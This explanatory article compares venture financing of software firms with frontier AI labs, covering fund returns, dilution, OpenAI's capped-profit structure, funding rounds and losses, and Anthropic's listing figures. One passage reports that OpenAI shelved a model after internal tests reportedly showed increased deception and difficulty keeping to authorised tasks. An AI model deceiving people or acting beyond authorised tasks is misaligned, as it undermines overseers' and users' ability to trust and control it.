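# Investing in frontier AI companies: how venture capital for AI labs differs from earlier software investing

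## How venture capital funded software companies

Venture capital is money that specialised funds put into young private companies in exchange for shares, which they hope to sell years later for many times what they cost. For several decades these funds have favoured software companies, which could build a first product for a few million dollars and then keep most of each extra dollar of sales. More recently they have bought shares in frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. These companies, which investors usually call AI labs or model developers, spend billions of dollars on computing before and after they have customers. They raise money from chip makers, cloud companies and sovereign wealth funds as well as from venture funds.

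### How a fund works

A venture firm raises its money in separate funds. Each fund is a partnership in which the firm picks the investments and the limited partners supply nearly all the cash. Limited partners are mostly university endowments, pension funds, foundations, insurers and rich families. They can lose no more than they put in, and they have no say in which companies the fund backs. A fund usually runs for about ten years. The firm makes its first investments in the early years, keeps some cash to invest further in the companies that do well, and then waits for exits, in which another company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. The firm typically charges around 2% of the fund a year and keeps about 20% of any profit, called carried interest.

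Most of a fund's investments fail or roughly return their cost. The fund can still profit because it can lose no more than its stake in any company, while the gain from a winner has no upper limit. Suppose a fund invests equally in 25 companies and wants to triple its money. If 24 of them return half their cost on average, the last one has to return 63 times its cost. Venture investors therefore turn away many sound businesses that might only double in value. They want to know how large a company could become if nearly everything went right.

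Investors release money in rounds to limit their losses on companies that fail. A seed round pays for a prototype. A Series A follows once the product has users, and a Series B once the company can show that it knows how to sell. Later rounds are named Series C, Series D and so on. Before each round, investors can review the company's progress and decide not to invest again. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth* that the firm used to write a cheque of $20 million to $60 million for a Series A or B and "call it a day".

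Investors in each round get preferred shares, while founders and employees hold ordinary ones. The most important right attached to preferred shares is the liquidation preference, which lets investors take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything in a sale. If a fund pays $10 million for 10% of a company that later sells for $30 million, the fund can take back its $10 million instead of the $3 million its stake would otherwise bring. This protects investors when a company does poorly or only moderately well. Snowflake, which stores and analyses other firms' data, is a typical case. In January 2020 the preferences on its shares totalled $935 million, almost exactly the shares' book value, according to Snowflake's *Form 10-Q* (2020), its first quarterly report after listing. When Snowflake listed that September, all 182 million preferred shares converted one for one into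 ordinary shares, ending the preference.

The lead investor in a round commonly also takes a board seat, which comes with a vote on the budget, on a sale of the company and on whether the chief executive stays. How forcefully venture firms use those votes has varied. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) listed venture firms' recent relaxation of their emphasis on governance as one of their three main worries about the industry.

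### What a stake returns

The price of a round is the post-money valuation, the value that the round puts on the whole company including the new cash. A fund that pays $10 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million owns 10%. It will own less later, because every further round creates new shares for somebody else. This fall in percentage is dilution, and in any one round it equals the new money divided by that round's post-money valuation. The fund's multiple, meaning what it gets back for each dollar invested, is then:

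**multiple = (exit value ÷ entry post-money valuation) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)**

where d₁ to dₙ are the dilutions in the rounds after the fund bought. New shares for employees dilute in the same way.

In a hypothetical example, a fund buys 10% of a company for $10 million, at a valuation of $100 million. Three later rounds sell 20%, 15% and 10% of the company to new investors, and the company then lists at $2 billion. The company's value has risen twentyfold, but the later rounds have reduced the fund's stake to 10% × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 6.12%. That stake is worth $122.4 million, or 12.2 times what the fund paid.

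In February 2020 Snowflake raised $479 million at a valuation of $12.4 billion, according to CRN's *Snowflake's IPO*. Snowflake reported the price of those shares as $38.77. Seven months later it listed at $120 a share, which valued the company at $42.4 billion including employees' options, according to Renaissance Capital's *Let it SNOW* (2020). The company's value had multiplied by 3.4, but the February investors' shares had multiplied by 3.1 because of dilution. Snowflake sold about 36 million new shares in the listing and the private sales alongside it, about 10% of the total, and 3.42 × 0.90 is 3.1. Investors who had bought at the previous round's price of $14.96, as some did in 2019, made eight times their money.

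Suppose the partners of a $500 million fund want to return three times that, or $1.5 billion. If one company has to supply the whole return and the fund still owns 10% of it at exit, the company must be worth $15 billion. If the fund owned 10% at entry and was then diluted by the three rounds in the invented example, the company must be worth $24.5 billion. Carried interest also raises the required value. For the limited partners to triple their own money after the firm takes a fifth of the profit, the fund must collect $1.75 billion, which means an exit of $17.5 billion if it still owns 10% at that point.

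Few start-ups become valuable enough for one stake to triple a venture fund's money. Zoom, the video-meeting company, was worth $9.2 billion at its listing price in April 2019. PitchBook (2019) listed two venture firms, Emergence Capital and Sequoia, as holding 12.2% and 11.1% of the company. Each stake was worth a little over $1 billion, enough to return a $500 million fund twice. A good fund usually has more than one winner, so it doesn't need the full amount from a single company, and it can also hold its shares after the listing. The calculation is still useful for judging a fund's size. With a 10% stake, a $5 billion fund would need an exit of $150 billion to triple its money from one company, and until recently almost no start-up had reached that value.

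### Why software fitted

Lerner and Nanda's first worry was that only a "very narrow band" of technologies meets the requirements of venture investors. Software easily meets them. Two a16z partners, Casado and Bornstein (2020), explain why in *The New Business of AI (and How It’s Different From Traditional Software)*. A company can write a program once and sell it many times, and each extra copy costs almost nothing.

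Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. When software came on disks, customers ran it on their own machines and paid for the electricity. When software runs over the internet, the seller pays a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft to run it. Even so, Casado and Bornstein considered gross margins of 60% to 80% or more normal for such software companies, compared with 30% to 50% for service businesses such as consultancies, which have to put new people on each project.

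Software subscriptions also bring in recurring revenue. Customers pay again each year unless they cancel, so a company can start the year expecting to keep most of last year's revenue. One measure of this revenue is annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is well above the revenue in the audited accounts. Another measure, net revenue retention, compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then. At 120%, a company would grow by a fifth without any new customers.

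Many business customers pay for software a year in advance, and their prepayments finance part of the growth that would otherwise need investors' money. A software company can also find out cheaply whether anyone wants its product. A dozen engineers can put a first version in front of users within a year or so, which is about what a seed round or a Series A pays for. Staged investing depends on this kind of early test, in which a small investment helps investors decide whether to make a larger one.

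Finally, the company owns its code. Customers who have built their work around a program find it costly to switch, and some programs become more useful as more people use them. Investors could therefore expect a leading software company to keep its customers and its margin long enough to recoup years of heavy spending on sales.

### Zoom and Snowflake at listing

Zoom is close to the ideal case. Snowflake is a harder one because it was already paying cloud companies for large amounts of computing on its customers' behalf. The table's figures for Zoom come from its *Prospectus* of April 2019. Those for Snowflake come from its first quarterly report and cover the last half-year before it listed. The values at listing come from PitchBook and Renaissance Capital and count only existing shares, not options.

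| | Zoom | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | April 2019 | September 2020 |
| Preferred shares on the books before listing | $160 million | $1,415 million |
| Accumulated losses before listing | $25 million | $872 million |
| Revenue | $330.5 million (year to January 2019) | $242.0 million (six months to July 2020) |
| Gross margin | 82% | 62% |
| Net result | $7.6 million profit | $171.3 million loss |
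| Sales and marketing, as a share of revenue | 56% | 79% |
| Research and development, as a share of revenue | 10% | 29% |
| Net revenue retention | 140% | 158% |
| Value at the listing price | $9.2 billion | $33.3 billion |

Zoom hardly used its investors' money. In the year to January 2017, it had revenue of $60.8 million and lost only $14,000. It sold $115 million of preferred shares that year and spent $15 million buying back some of its earliest ones. Two years later it held $176 million in cash and securities, more than the book value of all its outstanding preferred shares. Part of that cash came from customers who paid in advance. In the last year before the listing, these payments increased Zoom's deferred revenue, the amount it owed in future service, by $71.5 million. Zoom made a profit of $7.6 million that year, but its operations generated $51.3 million of cash. After $28.4 million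 of capital spending, free cash flow was about $23 million.

Zoom's revenue grew by $179.0 million that year, while the cost of delivering its service, mainly data centres, cloud hosting, telephone connections and support staff, grew by $30.2 million. That left 83 cents of each new dollar for other spending. Zoom spent most of that on finding more customers, since sales and marketing cost more than five times as much as research and development.

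Snowflake needed roughly nine times as much preferred capital and had lost most of a billion dollars by the time it listed. It charges customers for the data they store, the computing time they use and the data they move. It runs on other companies' clouds, so its own bill rises with each of these. Over the nine months to October 2020, its product revenue rose by $205.7 million compared with a year earlier, and its product costs rose by $62.2 million, of which $44.4 million went to cloud companies. So about 22 cents of each additional dollar of product revenue went to cloud companies, and 70 cents remained after all product costs.

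Snowflake's computing bill grew with every sale, but its gross profit still rose to 60% of revenue over those nine months, from 54% a year earlier, partly because it gave customers smaller discounts. Its losses came mainly from the cost of its sales force. The net loss for the nine months was $340 million, but operations used only $65 million of cash. Share-based pay and customers' advance payments account for nearly all of the difference.

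The two retention figures are not quite comparable. Zoom left out customers with ten employees or fewer, who are probably the most likely to cancel, and averaged the result over twelve months. Snowflake followed a fixed group of customers under contract from one year to the next, and counted those who stopped using the product as zero. Snowflake also warned that its rate would fall as its customers matured. The rate had fallen to 125% by January 2026, when quarterly revenue was $1.28 billion (Snowflake, 2026).

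Like later AI companies, Snowflake made a compute commitment, a contract to buy computing in future years that the buyer often has to pay for whether or not it uses the computing. Its IPO filing showed that it had promised to spend $1.2 billion on cloud services by July 2025, according to One News Page's *Snowflake says in its IPO paperwork that it committed to $1.2 billion*. By comparison, Zoom's non-cancellable obligations of every kind, including office leases, totaled $82 million. Snowflake could make the larger commitment with some confidence because it already had more than 3,000 customers whose use was growing by half or more each year.

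### The three computing bills of a model developer

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, describes what a model developer sells. Businesses connect their own software to its models and pay by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Consumers and office workers pay a monthly or yearly subscription for applications such as chatbots. The largest costs are talented staff and computing, and several labs rent computing from cloud companies because they own no large data centres. The computing bill has three parts, which fall due at different times.

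Before committing to a new model, a lab pays for research experiments, in which it trains many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and methods. Most of these never reach a customer. The lab then pays for training in the narrow sense, the large run that produces the model it will sell. It must pay for both before that model earns anything, and the cost is the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million. People in the industry often call the two together research compute. The last cost is inference, the computation of running the finished model, which the lab pays for each time somebody uses it. Inference costs therefore grow with use, much as Snowflake's cloud bill does.

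A software company also pays its engineers before it has sales, but it can keep selling the same program for years with modest upkeep, while a lab has to keep paying for new models. Casado and Bornstein described an early form of this in 2020, when companies were finding that training was not a one-time cost because they had to retrain their models as their data changed. They put the cost of training one model at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a Series A could easily cover. That figure is long out of date for a frontier model. Training is still a recurring cost, and competition is now a stronger reason for it than changing data was, since a rival's better model can take customers within months.

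Inference costs follow usage more closely than revenue. When a lab charges per token, usage and revenue rise together. But a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and uses the model all day costs far more to serve than one who opens it twice a week, and free users add costs without bringing in any revenue. A lab that expects more customers next year also has to reserve chips for inference now, and it may still owe the money if those customers do not come.

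Gross margin is therefore a weaker guide than it was at Zoom. Companies normally count inference for paying customers as a direct cost of revenue and put experiments and training under research and development. A model developer could report a 60% gross margin, as Snowflake did, and still lose a lot of money if each new model cost more than the gross profit on the last one. The reported margin also depends on how a company divides its costs between these categories, and Casado and Bornstein advised founders to measure their real variable costs and not let them "hide in R&D". They estimated gross margins of 50% to 60% at AI companies from interviews with several founders. That evidence is thin, and it came from small companies when few of them sold anything like today's general-purpose models.

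An AI lab can shift spending between serving customers and research because the same chips can often do both. Sarah Wang of a16z said on the Latent Space podcast that chips are scarce, so a lab has to divide them among its product, research that may produce results soon, and research that may produce them much later. A lab that gives more chips to customers will look financially healthier this year but may have a worse model to sell next year.

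Computing bills also make staged investing less effective. Casado said an ordinary software company could use new money only as fast as its engineers could put it to work. A model developer with ten or twenty people can use new money to build a better model within a year, then use that result to raise more. Wang said model developers put into research and development the money that software companies put into sales and marketing, and demand follows if the model is good enough. She added that this depends on more spending continuing to produce better models. Both invest in several such companies, so their optimism should be discounted somewhat, but the pattern they describe is awkward for a fund that prefers to invest in small steps. Much of the money for a large training run is spent before anyone can tell how good the finished model is. Funding rounds now also usually include companies that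 want to sell computing to the lab, and the contracts that come with their money can take months to negotiate.

All of this enters an early investor's return formula as dilution. If a company has to raise six more rounds and sells 15% of itself in each, the first fund ends with 38% of the percentage it started with, and the exit has to be more than two and a half times as large to give the same multiple as without dilution. Raising money at a higher valuation reduces the dilution. A lab that raises $10 billion sells 20% of itself at a post-money valuation of $50 billion, but only 2% at $500 billion.

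## OpenAI: a company that outgrew venture funds

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory that relied on donations. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would not pay for the computing they wanted. Over the next seven years the company took money from venture firms, Microsoft and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and then from Amazon, Nvidia and state-backed funds in the Gulf. It also changed its legal form twice, both times largely to attract investors.

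### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money while the non-profit's board kept control (OpenAI, 2019). Its founders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn up to an agreed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the non-profit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after $1 billion of returns.

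A venture fund could accept that limit, since even a fund with one winner among 25 companies needs that winner to return only 63 times the amount invested in it to triple the fund's money. Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among the first backers. Khosla's founder has said the firm invested $50 million.

Later investors each negotiated a lower limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to single digits. With a limit of nine, the same fund would lose money even if its winner reached the limit. For every $25 invested, it would get back $21, with $9 from the winner and $12 from the other 24 companies if those returned half their cost. Venture firms did buy some shares in 2023, but such a low limit suits a late investor who expects few failures, or one who wants something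 besides a return. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also agreed to let the limits rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years.

Besides giving up part of their profit, all investors signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its charter, a statement of its mission, came first, even if they lost their entire investment. Only directors with no financial stake could vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict, including when to pay investors.

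### Microsoft's money and terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, outside the first capped round. In return, according to Fortune (2019), it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if doing so would conflict with its mission, and it agreed to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

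In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more over several years, which took its total commitment to about $13 billion. According to press reports, much of this came as Azure computing credit. Such credit costs a cloud company less than its face value, because that value includes the company's profit margin. OpenAI also could not spend the credit with a rival cloud company.

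Microsoft received a capped claim on OpenAI's profits instead of ordinary shares. Under terms reported in 2023, it would get 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment, then 49% up to a limit. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes an order of payment in which the earliest investors and employees came first, then Microsoft, with whatever remained going to the non-profit. Microsoft's claim would pay nothing until OpenAI had profits to distribute, so it also took a share of revenue, reportedly 20%, which OpenAI owed even in years when it lost money. On 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, a full 20% would come to $2.6 billion.

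Very few venture funds had $10 billion in total in 2023, and none owned data centres. A fund would also have had to wait for a listing or a sale to make any money, whereas Microsoft could earn some of its investment back each month as OpenAI's supplier.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did. It had committed $13 billion without getting the board seat a lead investor usually takes.

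Investors had to use other means. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also had money at stake, because the venture firm Thrive Capital was about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, with a mostly new board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal later concluded that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances.

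Microsoft had influence because it could hire OpenAI's whole staff the following week and give them computing power, which a venture fund with the same stake could not have offered. Later investors sought protection in their contracts instead, and the next two funding rounds both depended on OpenAI changing its legal form.

### The 2024 round and SoftBank's money

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Thrive led the round, and Reuters reported that the firm committed about $1.2 billion, some of it through a special-purpose vehicle, a fund that holds a single company and lets a firm invest outsiders' money alongside its own. Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, also took part. Fortune (2024)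 judged that some of the technology companies then in talks were less interested in a financial return than in staying close to OpenAI and keeping access to its technology.

In the new funding round, investors bought interests that would convert into shares once OpenAI became a conventional for-profit company. If it did not do so within two years, they could reportedly ask for their money back. Clauses like this are rare in venture capital, where investors normally accept a company's legal structure when they buy.

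In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank agreed to supply $30 billion and to find other investors for the rest. The first $10 billion arrived that spring, and the remainder was due by the end of the year. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then.

Even a very large venture fund of $5 billion would have needed eight times its capital to provide this round. SoftBank is a listed company that can borrow against its other holdings or sell them. It took out loans to pay the first instalment, and later in the year sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its commitments to OpenAI. This made SoftBank's shareholders and lenders more dependent on a single start-up than a venture fund's limited partners would usually accept. Fund agreements commonly limit how much of a fund can go into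 one company.

### Ordinary shares replace the cap

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors exchanged their capped interests for shares with uncapped returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

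The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. That claim would have covered most of OpenAI's value if the company had become as valuable as its founders hoped in 2019. But the Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors.

OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on new commercial terms, in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Under that agreement, Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. In December 2025, SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its commitment, which brought its stake in OpenAI to about 11%.

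### $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI announced commitments of $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or reaches a technological milestone. The three companies had already committed that $110 billion in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). The other $12 billion came from a wider group that for the first time included individual investors.

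Venture firms helped lead even this round. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026) lists the leaders as SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, the investment firms TPG and T. Rowe Price, and the venture arm of the hedge fund D.E. Shaw. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the money, so the venture firms probably had little say over the terms. If the $297 billion total in AlgeriaTech's *The Largest Private Round in History* is right, the round equalled about two fifths of all the money start-ups worldwide raised that quarter.

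The price was as much of an obstacle as the size. A fund that invested at $852 billion would need OpenAI to be worth about $2.6 trillion to triple its money, and more after dilution. Amazon and Nvidia also expect to sell OpenAI computing and chips, so they can profit from the deal even if their shares earn only a modest return. The round diluted SoftBank's stake from 11% to 9.4%, but its $30 billion buys another 3.5%, which should bring its stake to about 13%.

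### The 2025 accounts

Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and published their main figures in June 2026. The Financial Times verified them, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). The amounts below come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the gross margins are calculated from those amounts.

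| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

The eightfold increase in Zitron's title is in the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. The operating loss, which measures the business itself, grew 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times. Most of the difference comes from a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants. Before the restructuring, OpenAI recorded investors' convertible interests as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. OpenAI did not pay the $41.55 billion to anyone. With smaller items such as interest, the charge brought the total net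 loss to $60.35 billion, of which OpenAI attributed $21.82 billion to other owners of its subsidiaries.

OpenAI's operating loss is large even without the charge. Between 2024 and 2025, revenue rose by $9.37 billion and the cost of revenue by $4.85 billion, so OpenAI kept 48 cents of each additional dollar as gross profit, compared with 83 cents for Zoom in the year before it listed. Spending on sales and marketing rose by $4.62 billion, slightly more than the increase in gross profit, and spending on research and development rose by $11.37 billion. The true gross margin may be lower than 43% if OpenAI counts part of the cost of serving free users as marketing, as companies with free products sometimes do.

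OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, half of all its costs and more than Microsoft had committed to invest in OpenAI up to 2023. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training, and $6.05 billion was cost of revenue. Microsoft has to pay for data centres and electricity out of that money, so only part of it is profit. OpenAI also earned revenue from its investors. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million, or 6.6% of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft paid it $303 million.

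In mid-2025 documents for investors, described by Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion that year against $13 billion of sales. Sales almost exactly matched the forecast, but costs came to $34 billion. Part of the gap may be employees' share-based pay, which uses no cash and which companies often leave out of such forecasts. The same documents projected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030.

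### Growth and a stall in 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Adding the loss to revenue gives adjusted costs of $16.8 billion and $20.9 billion, so costs rose by $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that the Financial Times reported. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the growth to new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater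 focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for customers.

OpenAI told investors in November that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. This was more than four times the quarter's revenue because sales were rising. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's internal target. People inside the company attributed the stall to customers not increasing their spending, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI's measure is partly a forecast because it adds a projection of customers' usage to revenue from active subscriptions.

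Investors already had reason to treat the number with care. In October, OpenAI gave an annualized revenue figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026).

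In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that disappointed customers in November. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said the model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had already spent the money to train it. Shareholders had no vote on the decision and probably could not have judged it, since the evidence was in OpenAI's internal tests. The delay may have reduced autumn sales, but releasing a deceptive model to business customers could have cost OpenAI much more.

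OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A July presentation had projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). That was $27 billion less than OpenAI had projected in May, even though its planned spending on computing and infrastructure had reached about $856 billion, compared with a February target of around $600 billion for computing. The two spending figures may not cover the same things. Stan explains that the deficit can shrink while spending grows because partners finance much of the construction. A partner can borrow to build a data centre and charge OpenAI for using it over many years.

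A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash and the July projection still holds, OpenAI needs about $100 billion more before the end of 2030. That projection may already be too low, given how far 2026 has overshot.

### The unfinished round and the listing

OpenAI started looking for up to $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors resisted the price, and in October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Coatue, a New York investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were to lead the round. OpenAI was also negotiating for computing capacity from the UAE, so some of these investors, like Microsoft and Amazon before them,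 might have had an interest in its computing as well as its shares.

OpenAI received a first $11 billion in early November from investors including SoftBank and MGX, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion rather than the original target of $1.5 trillion, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC for the higher total of $15 billion. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) recounts that the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion in December, and that OpenAI had by then cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and given investors more time. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their firm's wealthy clients wanted to take part, and spoke of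 "lots of arm twisting" among existing investors.

Earlier investors have still done well on paper at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The returns in this table assume that OpenAI receives all of the $122 billion, and they don't account for new employee shares or any adjustments in the restructuring.

| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Value of $1 invested, at $1.25 trillion |
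|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% | $5.90 |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% | $3.60 |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | $1.50 |

Nobody has shown that investors could sell large holdings at that price. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027. Altman said in September that listing then would be "ill-advised". By December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improves (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Delaying the listing could also delay Amazon's $35 billion, and borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from the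 major credit agencies.

### Two readings of the losses

People who think OpenAI is building a lead can point to its research budget. Without its $19.18 billion of research and development, the 2025 operating loss would have been $1.74 billion. On this view, OpenAI's revenue nearly covers its other costs, and the company is choosing to invest in better models while the market is young. Its gross margin rose 14 percentage points in a year. Sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and now make up more than half of revenue, so OpenAI depends less on consumers, who can cancel at any time. A company spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI was still in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential.

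However, OpenAI probably cannot stop the research and keep its customers. Forlini describes Google's newest model taking market share within weeks of its release, and quotes an early tester who did not recommend GPT-6.2 over Anthropic's model for coding. If customers move whenever a rival has a better model, research is closer to a running cost than to an investment, and the larger operating loss is the relevant figure.

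Zitron saw no clear route to profit in the 2025 accounts, and the third-quarter results can support the same view. OpenAI cut prices and revenue jumped, but costs rose by more than revenue, and the growth then stopped for two months. Anthropic had higher revenue that quarter, even allowing for differences in how the two companies count cloud sales, and an operating loss of only $567 million. So competing at the frontier does not by itself explain losses on OpenAI's scale. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

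Net revenue retention would help decide between these readings by showing whether last year's customers are spending more or less after the price cuts, but OpenAI has not published it. Two flat months are weak evidence after a quarter of nearly 50% growth, but together with the price cuts they make the pessimistic reading more likely than it looked in early November. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. If annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion all year and costs did not change, the $40 billion cash deficit it expects for 2027 would grow to about $95 billion, less any savings on inference from lower use.

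## Anthropic: what the first full accounts of an AI lab show

OpenAI's accounts became public through a leak. Anthropic, its closest rival and the developer of the Claude models, published its own on 26 October 2026, when it filed to list on the Nasdaq. It added third-quarter figures in an amendment a week later. Auditors have checked its annual figures but not those for 2026. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

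Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, when revenue was $41 million. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of revenue came from customers, mostly businesses, who pay for what they use, and most of the rest came from subscriptions.

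Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending nine times as much as they had a year earlier, partly because many had barely started using Claude at the time. Zoom's rate was 140% and Snowflake's was 158% when they went public. More than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them at least $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

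### Gross margin before and after research

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That is a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It is slightly above Zoom's 82% and far above Snowflake's 62% and the 43% that OpenAI reported for 2025.

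Anthropic's high gross margin is also recent. Serving costs had risen 135% in a year, so they must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 12%. Over the following year, Anthropic kept 91 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as gross profit, more than Zoom did in the year before it went public.

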